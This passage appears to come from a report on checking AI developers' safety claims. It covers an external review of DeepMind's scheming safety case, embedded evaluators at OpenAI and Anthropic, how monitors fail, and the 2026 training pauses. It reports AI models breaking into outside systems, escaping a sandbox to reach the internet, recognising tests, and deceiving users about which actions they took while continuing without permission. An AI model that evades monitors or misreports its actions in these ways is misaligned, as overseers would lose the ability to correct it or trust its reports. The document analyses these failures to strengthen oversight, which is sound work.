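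The formula leaves out lost customers, private lawsuits and the possibility that several false statements count as several violations, all of which could still deter a developer. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Those are allegations, but defending such a case costs money whatever the outcome.

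Other omissions make the formula too optimistic. A good-faith defence lowers the chance that a detected falsehood leads to a penalty. The manager who benefits from a false report may have left before the company is penalised. Both probabilities are also guesses, and *d* will be low if inspectors use the same incomplete log that caused the monitor's error. Above all, the formula assumes that the company knows its report is false, so it does not apply to a company that reports falsely because its monitor failed.

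### Reviewing a safety case from published documents

The chance of detection depends partly on whether an inspector can recognise a weak argument. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this argument could support a decision to use the model.

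Six people with experience in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing spent about one day a week on the review for three months. To avoid groupthink, each first read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts. They then checked its scope and logic, worked out for themselves how the model might cause harm, and weighed the evidence. To check the logic, two reviewers each took one branch of the argument and then criticised each other's work. Finally, the group wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

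DeepMind's argument has three steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning some understanding of its own circumstances.
2. Tests show that the model lacks at least one of these.
3. The model therefore cannot cause severe harm.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but the reviewers had trouble establishing what it covered. The safety case did not define severe harm, so they used their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion or more than 100 deaths from a single incident. They could not tell whether "the model" included its tools, memory and safeguards, or whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the argument in a real release decision or had written it as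 research. DeepMind expected the argument to hold for immediate successors within four months but named no measurable sign that it had expired.

#### Oversight asserted rather than shown

The first premise depends on ordinary human oversight. DeepMind argued that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause it. DeepMind labelled its support for this claim "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found no formal threat model, worked example or case study, only a short passage asserting that oversight of employees has historically stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over a company. They called this a weak, intuitive analogy. AI systems act faster than employees, many copies can make the same mistake at once, and they can produce more work than people can review. The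 safety case also did not specify who would oversee the model or how.

The reviewers offered two counterexamples in which software caused major damage without any stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after an erroneous software release sent over four million orders to the market within 45 minutes.

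Both cases show that ordinary controls can let one very damaging change through. Because they were accidents, they don't show that a saboteur would escape detection, though a deliberate error may look just like an accidental one. CrowdStrike is the stronger example because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold.

#### How much a failed test proves

For the second premise, the reviewers asked whether the test results would be more likely if the model lacked the dangerous abilities than if it had them. In an invented example, someone starts out 50% sure that a model can't act stealthily, and the model then fails a stealth test. A model without the ability would fail 95% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 5% of the time, the failure multiplies the odds that the ability is absent by 19, making the person 95% sure. If a model with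 the ability would fail half the time, because the test is too narrow or the model deliberately underperforms, the failure multiplies those odds by only 1.9, making the person 66% sure.

Barrett and colleagues gave no such figures, because any estimates would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use.

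#### The developer's response

Before the review began, DeepMind clarified its main claim. The reviewers understood that the company had made the claim broad on purpose, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. That makes the missing support for oversight more serious. DeepMind also had a chance to comment on a draft, but appears not to have published a reply. Its safety case had already acknowledged several objections, and one of the counter-cases built on them.

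The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually clear argument and regarded the gaps as typical of the field. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias towards finding it safe. They applied the standards for a real release decision, so some of their criticism would be too harsh for a research paper. Bloomfield helped to create the review method, Assurance 2.0, so the paper's favourable verdict on it is not independent.

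### Evaluators inside the company

DeepMind's staff could probably have answered many of the reviewers' questions in an afternoon. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer, with access to its internal systems and staff, and can ask such questions directly. Anthropic announced the field's first embedded partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture, in mid-September 2026. Shortly before, Altman had promised that OpenAI would give outside evaluators "employee-like access".

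At Anthropic, evaluators from Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, are to have access comparable to an employee's. They can observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. A harsh report could cost Accenture income from the joint business as well as its evaluation fee. Readers of its reports could not rule out that Accenture had softened a finding, though these business ties do not prove that it would.

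The companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Anthropic has acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. In a statement quoted by CNBC (2026), it favoured pooled or government money in the long term. It was also discussing pilots with METR and other non-profit evaluators, in which the evaluators would use their own funds.

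#### The pilot at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, separate from their investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The two worked under escort, on devices that never left the building, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found gaps in the monitoring of OpenAI's agents. The Straits Times reports in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that OpenAI told them it had repaired everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

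OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not disclose the redacted material on their own. Readers of the summary therefore can't tell whether anything important is missing. METR had better terms for an earlier study of four developers. It stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. METR expects more transparency in future evaluations.

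#### The agreements of November 2026

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Each has a different task.

- *Apollo Research* is sending six people for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their controls, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
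- *METR* will look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within that run. A second, broader assessment of the monitors depends on further agreement.
- *Transluce* will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
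- *Goodfire* will study the internal workings of models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of them.

Apollo's published terms are a useful model for other agreements because they let OpenAI restrict evidence without preventing Apollo from reporting candidly. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but not because the information is unfavourable, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* explains. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence from its two public reports, but Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. For example, it could write "We found no subversion, but we could not examine two of the five weeks", so that readers know how much weight to give the result.

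The table includes conditions that the AI newsletter thezvi quotes or describes.

| Evaluator and developer | Access | Main limit | Funding and other ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's | No agreed standard for what it reports | Anthropic pays, and the two share a business group |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Code, documents and some technical staff | A public summary, with redactions that they could not disclose | METR takes no payment |
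| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and approved staff | OpenAI may redact evidence, but Apollo may explain the effect | Earlier joint research with OpenAI |
| METR at OpenAI, from November | Model versions and monitoring records from one training run | Narrower than METR had proposed | METR takes no payment |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, internal tests and their results | No public results on models that only OpenAI uses | Planned follow-on work in 2027 |
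| Goodfire at OpenAI | The workings of models in training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Reportedly declined a takeover by OpenAI |

Refusing payment doesn't remove every incentive. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that developers have given the organisation access and computing credit. METR has acknowledged that such benefits encourage a cordial relationship with the developers. It has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some developers' staff and that some of its people have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. These disclosures let readers take the ties into account, but they don't show how much the ties matter.

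Critics of the November agreements mostly object to the gap between what Altman promised and what OpenAI delivered. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two of the four seem able to interview staff. OpenAI must approve in advance the staff Apollo interviews. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. thezvi adds that none of the four tasks is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

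Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further and argues that an assessment can't be independent when the developer has the final say over much of it. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, which is a reason to check its claims against the published terms. Those terms largely support the criticism about access, but they don't show that the assessments are worthless. If METR finds serious misconduct in a single training run, the finding is just as important under a narrow agreement, and the narrow scope matters most when an evaluator finds nothing.

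#### The developers' case for limits

Developers worry that an evaluator could take trade secrets to a rival. The concern is reasonable, since METR has worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single study. Attackers would also be interested in an evaluator's laptop if it held a description of an unrepaired security flaw. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for a secure working area on the company's premises, dispute resolution, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

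OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. Evaluators may ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and they can ask OpenAI to formally confirm what they have learned in informal conversations. The company sometimes discloses embarrassing facts about itself. In its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

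Security justifies restricting copying, entry and the publication of unrepaired flaws, but it is a much weaker reason for hiding that something has been redacted. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers who must keep evidence confidential state that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, let trusted reviewers examine it under controlled access.

#### Time, and reliance on AI

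Short testing periods limit what outsiders can detect. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, and OpenAI agreed on five business days of testing for GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio got four, so it reduced the scope of its work. NPR reports that AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

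Evaluators who are short of time delegate work to AI. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, although they considered the agents' judgement much worse than a human researcher's. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An outside review can therefore depend on the same kind of AI summary that it is supposed to check. It would help readers to know how many of the summaries a person compared with the original transcripts.

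### Employees as a source

Employees can tell an evaluator which records to ask for. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual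 property. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the three dismissed researchers said in a joint letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

OpenAI says an internal investigation found that all three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders described a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had written about. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. They also agreed with the letter that preserving monitorability requires a commitment from the whole industry, and said again that they were committed to outside assessors. In an earlier statement, quoted from the Wall Street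 Journal in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI accused the three of mishandling information "outside established company procedures".

These statements do not settle who is right. An employer may have good reasons not to publish the details of a confidentiality breach, but withholding them would also help to hide a pretext. To decide between the accounts, a neutral investigator would need the messages, the policies and the company's reasons at the time.

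The dismissals can discourage other employees from speaking, whichever account is true. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones. California's law may not reassure them, because it protects disclosures to authorities and certain colleagues but does not list private evaluators. A developer could help by giving staff a written list of what they may tell each evaluator and letting evaluators meet staff without a manager present.

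Even willing employees give evaluators leads rather than proof. Under Apollo's terms, its evaluators can publish what they learn from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

### What financial audit can teach

An article in Fortune (2026) argued that independent verification could become a mark of credibility for AI developers, as financial audits did for companies. In an audit, managers draw up the accounts and an outside auditor checks a sample of entries against other records, such as invoices. The auditor also asks banks directly to confirm the company's balances, then publishes an opinion in a standard form. The law requires listed companies to be audited.

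Auditors also have a history of conflicts of interest. The energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001 after misreporting its finances, had paid its auditor large consulting fees. American law now bars auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit, and a public oversight board inspects the auditors. Companies still pay for their own audits, so being paid by a developer need not disqualify an evaluator. But the arrangement between Accenture and Anthropic has no comparable restrictions on other business, and no such board inspects it.

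The comparison with financial auditing fails in several places. An auditor can check a company's balance with its bank, but an evaluator often has only the developer's logs of an agent's session. Hugging Face and Services Australia also had records because the agents had entered their systems, but most misconduct inside a company leaves no trace elsewhere. Auditors work to detailed accounting standards, while evaluators have no agreed measure of whether a model is safe enough. A model may also behave differently during a test, a problem auditors don't have with money in a bank account. And an audit mainly covers a past year, whereas people want an evaluator to predict how a model will behave next month.

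A law requiring outside evaluation would give evaluators more bargaining power, but it would not supply the methods. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively. Evaluators are also short of people. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. Fortune's view that the technical talent already exists, and that only a system requiring and rewarding evaluation is missing, therefore seems too optimistic.

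In September 2026 California's governor signed two bills, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state registry of AI auditors. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom promotes such organisations, argues that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large developers for revenue and approve whatever they see. Licensing evaluators would reduce that risk only if the licensing body also checked their work.

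### A checklist for an outside review

| Question | An encouraging answer | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly did the reviewers test? | A named claim, system version and period | "The company's safety" |
| Who chose the sample and the people they interviewed? | The reviewers | The developer |
| Did they have a record that the developer did not produce? | Logs from an affected customer or supplier | The developer's summaries alone |
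| Did they have enough time? | They set the schedule, or explain what they left out | A few days before a release, with no account of the gaps |
| How did they use AI? | People compared a random sample of its findings with the originals | The reviewers do not state how they checked it |
| Who paid, and what other business do they share? | Pooled or independent money, with all ties disclosed | The developer is also a major client or partner |
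| What could the developer remove? | Specified secrets, and the reviewers may describe the effect | The reviewers may not disclose the redactions |
| Did anyone check the repairs? | The reviewers repeated the test afterwards | The developer reports that it fixed the problem |
| What has changed since? | The same model, tools and monitor are in use | A new version with the old review attached |

Few reviews would satisfy every row, and one that falls short may still have found something important. Anyone who cites a review should state its limits along with its result. For the pilot at OpenAI, "Outside experts reviewed the monitoring, and OpenAI fixed the problems" would be too reassuring. A more accurate version is "Two outside researchers examined the monitoring as it stood on 21 July 2026 and found gaps. OpenAI says it has repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers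 had not verified the repairs when they published their summary."

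## Deciding what to allow when reports or monitors cannot be relied on

An organisation may learn from a failed retest, an outside review or an employee's warning that it has relied on a false report or a weak monitor. It then has to decide what its AI system may still do. It rarely needs to shut everything down, because different permissions depend on different safeguards. To withdraw only the affected permissions, it has to know which safeguards each one depends on.

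### Five steps

Suppose the invented company's monitor has failed its retest on unauthorised permission changes but still catches deleted tests.

1. *List what each permission depends on.* The company should do this before anything fails. The list has to include indirect dependencies, such as the fourth row of the table below.
2. *Identify what has failed.* If the new model describes permission changes in a way that confuses the monitor, the problem may end there. If the log omits some commands, the result for deleted tests is in doubt too.
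3. *Withdraw the permissions that depended on it.* The company should revoke the agent's credentials, including in sessions already running. Telling the agent to stop would mean relying on it to obey and to report truthfully that it had.
4. *Preserve the records.* Staff suspend the routine deletion of logs and copy the current state before anyone resets or repairs anything. They then search back to the last test that the monitor passed. If that was three months ago, about 130,000 sessions need checking, but a program can compare the access settings before and after each one.
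5. *Set the conditions for restoring the permissions.* The company writes them down before the repair begins, because people will find reasons to accept a lower score once a deadline is close. Here the monitor might have to catch at least 65 of 100 new planted changes, in a test run by someone who did not make the repair.

| What the agent may do | Why the company accepts it | After the failed retest |
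|---|---|---|
| Edit a separate copy of the code | Nothing in the copy reaches customers | Continues |
| Merge small changes without a reviewer | The monitor catches deleted tests | Continues |
| Change who can access a system | The monitor catches unauthorised changes | Stops |
| Create accounts for subordinate agents | The same alerts, since each account comes with access rights | Stops |
| Delete old customer records | A person approves each deletion after reading the agent's summary | Continues, until someone finds a false summary |

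### A known failure and a missing test

A company often has no evidence about whether its monitor works. Suppose it gives the agent a new tool for editing a database, and nobody has yet tested the monitor by planting a violation that uses the tool. The monitor might catch every misuse or none.

The company shouldn't rely on a monitor that is known to have failed or one that nobody has tested. After a known failure, the company has to look for past harm, tell the people affected and repair the monitor. If nobody has tested the monitor, the company has to test it, and may find nothing to repair. In the meantime, the agent can use the tool on a copy of the database. The company should also set a date for the test, or the monitor may still be untested two years later.

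Managers who confuse the two situations make opposite mistakes. Some hear "no evidence of a problem" and assume an untested monitor works. Others treat every untested feature as an emergency, and their staff soon stop mentioning them.

Under Zhu and Cai's principle of "justified delegation", anyone who wants to widen an agent's scope of action must have evidence supporting provenance (a record of where things came from), limits on the agent's authority, detection of failures, safe recovery and suitable human control. They offer this as a heuristic, not a certifiable score. Applied strictly, the principle would block most new uses, because nobody has such evidence at the start. A trial on a copy of the database is one way to gather it.

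### A test for small, repeated harms

Where a harm is modest and a company can pay for it, a comparison of costs and benefits may be enough. The company allows an action if

*B > r × u × H*

where *B* is the benefit of allowing it once, *r* is the rate of harmful attempts, *u* is the share of attempts that nobody stops in time, and *H* is the harm from one that succeeds.

Suppose the benefit is $2 a session and one session in 2,000 contains a harmful attempt. If a successful attempt does $1,000 of damage, the average loss is $0.50 a session even if nobody stops any attempts, so the company can allow the action without a monitor. If the damage is $100,000, the average loss without a monitor is $50 a session. To bring that below $2, the company must stop more than 96% of attempts.

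The next table is based on the earlier measurements of the company's monitor, the same rate of one attempt in 2,000 sessions, and the assumption that a person who sees a violation always stops it in time.

| Arrangement | Share unstopped | Largest harm the company can accept |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100% | $4,000 |
| Reviewers read 30 of 103 alerts | 77% | About $5,200 |
| Reviewers read every alert | 21% | About $19,000 |
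| A much better monitor, with every alert read | 4% | $100,000 |

With so few alerts read, the monitor makes little difference to what the company can safely allow. Its cost also reduces the benefit. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it watches. If a session uses $3 of computing, a similar overhead would reduce the $2 benefit to $1.40. For the $100,000 harm, the share that may go unstopped would then fall from 4% to 2.8%.

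#### When the monitor supplied the numbers

A company usually estimates the rate of attempts from its monitor's alerts, so a failed monitor distorts the test of whether the company needs a monitor.

Suppose the company believes the monitor catches 80% of attempts, when it catches only 40%. Working back from the alerts, the company infers half the true number of attempts. It also assumes 20% go unstopped, when 60% do. Its estimate of the loss is therefore one-sixth of the true figure. If the monitor catches nothing, the company estimates an attempt rate of zero and, following the formula, allows everything.

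After such a failure, the company needs to estimate the rate of attempts from another source, such as customer complaints, a program that compares settings, or a random sample of sessions that people read in full. With a $2 benefit and a $1,000 harm, the company can do without a monitor only if fewer than one session in 500 contains an attempt. Showing this with 95% confidence takes a random sample of about 1,500 sessions with no attempts. At 10.8 minutes a session, the reading alone would take 270 hours. Until that is done, the cautious course is to use the highest rate that the evidence does not exclude.

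#### Harms that averages do not fit

A $100 million harm that gets through once in 100 million sessions causes an average loss of $1 per session, so the formula allows the action. But the company would need about 300 million clean sessions to support a rate that low, which would take more than 570 years at 10,000 a week. One such loss could also bankrupt the company and leave its customers to bear the rest. Later profits cannot make up for some harms, such as a death or the publication of someone's medical history.

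thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, draws a similar line for accidents during training. Some expected damage may be acceptable if it stays well within what the developer can pay, and the developer does pay. Unbounded damage is a different matter. For catastrophic or irreversible harms, a company should set the averages aside and refuse the action unless something other than the doubtful monitor prevents the harm.

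### Designs that need less trust

Several designs reduce how much depends on a report or a monitor. Each has a cost, and each still takes something on trust.

| Design | What it costs | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | People take back some of the work | Somebody foresaw how the remaining permissions could do harm |
| Reversible actions | Storage, and a wait before changes become final | Somebody notices the harm while it can still be undone |
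| Separate approval for irreversible actions | Reviewers' time and slower work | The approver has true evidence, and the action is correctly labelled as irreversible |
| Records the system cannot alter | Storage, and more private data to protect | The entries were true and complete to begin with |
| Stopping when a monitor goes silent | Work halts whenever the monitor breaks | A monitor that has stopped working also falls silent |

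*Narrower permissions* limit the harm an agent can do even when nobody is watching. Manheim and Homewood note that fixed limits can be enough on their own only where designers can specify every relevant situation in advance, as with the automatic control of a fuel pump. A general-purpose agent's work is harder to specify, but its tools can be narrow. Zhu and Cai note that when an agent calls a tool with a named operation and stated values, the receiving service can check who is asking, reject invalid requests and record what happened. For example, a refund tool could reject any refund above $50. An agent that uses a mouse and keyboard to operate the same account is harder to check.

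*Making actions reversible* is suited to deletions and changes to code. For example, the company might keep deleted records for 30 days before erasing them. A delay like this gives no protection against a leaked password, and little against a fault that people usually discover in the third month.

*Separate approval* can cover only a small share of the work. If 2% of the company's 10,000 weekly sessions include a request for an irreversible action, reviewing those requests carefully takes 36 hours a week. The approver also has to be someone who isn't waiting for the result. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), when the misalignment monitor for GPT-6 Astra pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be asked to review the action before the task continues. That user knows the task well but wants it finished.

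*Records the system cannot alter* help investigators establish what happened. OpenAI recommends storing agents' transcripts in accounts where data cannot be edited once written, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. An agent could still write false entries in such an account, so the platform should write the entries instead.

*Stopping by default* is part of Control Room, a system that OpenAI announced in November 2026 for its research computers. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Every research job gets an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. When a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room refuses the job's further requests, and the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the software stores recent permissions to cope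 with the number of requests. OpenAI put the check in this software rather than in researchers' own code because their code varies and changes often.

If Control Room fails, no model output gets through. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this rule already covered research on the most advanced models and was due to cover the rest within days. OpenAI also checks constantly for models running outside the system, because Control Room cannot stop a job that never sends it a permission request.

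The 35 seconds run from the decision to stop the job, so they exclude the time needed to detect and judge a problem. Control Room also can't help if a monitor keeps running but no longer detects violations, because no order to stop will arrive.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an early case in which the company went through most of the five steps. During limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and added a monitor that follows whole sessions. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored access,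 again with limits. The replay was a sensible condition for restoring access, but it could test only for failures that had already happened, and OpenAI itself judged how severe the misses were.

#### August

The August pause had two triggers. The Hugging Face break-in revealed a failure in OpenAI's monitoring, which had not covered all the training and other work in which models used tools. Early results also suggested that Astra might have "Critical" cyber capability, meaning roughly that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Nobody had yet shown that the existing safeguards were enough for such a model.

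OpenAI acted on the second trigger before it had confirmed Astra's Critical rating. On 7 August it said it would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported, and it confirmed the rating on 1 September. OpenAI's risk policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model even if nobody plans to release it. An internal advisory group recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision.

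Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped research jobs in which a model could run code or use tools with internet access. It then assessed the jobs one at a time and gave safety research priority in the move to more secure systems. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, then restarted it under new safety and security requirements.

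Those requirements included stronger isolation, wider monitoring and more evidence of alignment. OpenAI's August announcement set no threshold for the alignment evidence, so outsiders could see that training had restarted but not whether the restart was justified. *Path to Astra* later supplied some evidence of alignment. In simulated tests modelled on the Hugging Face case, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. The difference is large, but Astra tends to recognise tests, which weakens the evidence.

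#### September

In September a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet and contacted a public chatbot. This time the monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the sandbox had failed, so any permission OpenAI had granted on the assumption that the model could not get online was no longer justified. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models.

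Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, calls this the responsible approach given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. The company had restricted what the models could access instead of relying on faster detection. It still has to test the barrier, and its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes gaps that OpenAI's models found when the company had them search for weaknesses.

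#### The shelved release

OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model failed to report honestly. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal in an interview quoted by thezvi that the model had regressed from GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It was more deceptive and did not always tell users truthfully which actions it had or hadn't taken. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

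The two faults make each other worse, because a user who gets a false account of what an agent did can't tell that the agent went too far. OpenAI cancelled the release, a decision separate from the training pause. It hopes to use the same base model for further training and later versions, which would have to pass the same kinds of test.

#### Anthropic

In mid-August, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But by the end of the month, after its models had broken into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

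A company that halts a dangerous evaluation also loses evidence about what its models can do. It needs another source of that evidence before it restores the permissions that depended on the evaluation.

### Safety cases before training continues

In each of these cases, work went ahead until somebody found a reason to stop it. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed the opposite default. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. An untested monitor would then delay a run just as a failed monitor would, because neither supports the argument that the run is safe.

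*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already called for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties safety cases to deployment. A safety case written shortly before release would have come too late for the break-ins of July and September, which happened during evaluation and training.

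OpenAI's guidelines call for live monitoring that misses little, alerts that reach someone on call, and automatic pausing before a run does harm. They also recommend setting a limit on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, and blocking the run if the model exceeds it. Staff imagine how the run could go wrong and record their dissent in advance. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must all approve.

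OpenAI describes a full safety case as an "aspirational north star", and its September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. Raj reports that OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job involving agents, and *Managing frontier AI risk* adds a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public.

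Control Room can require an approved case for a job, but it can't ensure that the case is sound. If the case relies on a monitor's detection rate for last month's model, the job will run even though the argument is out of date. The approvers named in the guidelines also all work for the company that delays would hurt. thezvi would give the board and technical staff a veto as well, and doubts that the whole list would make a sufficient case for a much more capable system.

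thezvi's most useful suggestion concerns what counts as an incident. OpenAI should record one as soon as a model intends or attempts misconduct, even if a safeguard blocks it or the model abandons the attempt. The benefit test shows why this matters, because it needs the rate of attempts. A company that counts only successful break-ins will underestimate that rate whenever its safeguards happen to hold.

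### Cost and delay

The most immediate objection is that these measures are expensive. OpenAI wrote that its higher security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts estimated the computing cost of investigating the Hugging Face break-in alone at between $4 million and $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A small company might be unable to afford any of these measures. False alarms can also slow or stop users' legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

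A company can limit the disruption of a pause by stopping only the work that depended on the failed safeguard. During the August pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on its products. Carrying on can also cause harm, some of it to outsiders. Hugging Face had to investigate and repair a break-in caused by a test it had no part in. But nobody can observe the harm that a pause prevented, so a manager who ordered one will find it easier to prove the disruption than the benefit.

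### Competitors who keep going

A developer that stops alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, and this concern has already changed company rules. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its safeguards. OpenAI writes in its framework, as quoted by AiNews, that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to confirm the facts rigorously first.

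Competition makes pauses harder but has not prevented them. OpenAI paused in August even though Anthropic saw no need to and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. But those pauses were short, and a company's leaders can reverse a voluntary decision as easily as they made it. An overseer shouldn't assume that a developer would stay paused for six months while a rival took its customers.

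Common rules would help, because no company would then be alone in stopping. If rivals privately agreed to hold back releases, they might face problems under competition law, whereas obeying a statute does not raise those problems. In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) set out OpenAI's case for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do.

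By 1 December OpenAI had also proposed shared capability thresholds. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models exceeded one. At the first threshold, the criteria would focus mainly on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also leaves enforcement open. If each company measures its own models, one that understates their capability can keep training while a more honest rival stops, so common thresholds would need a check on the figures.

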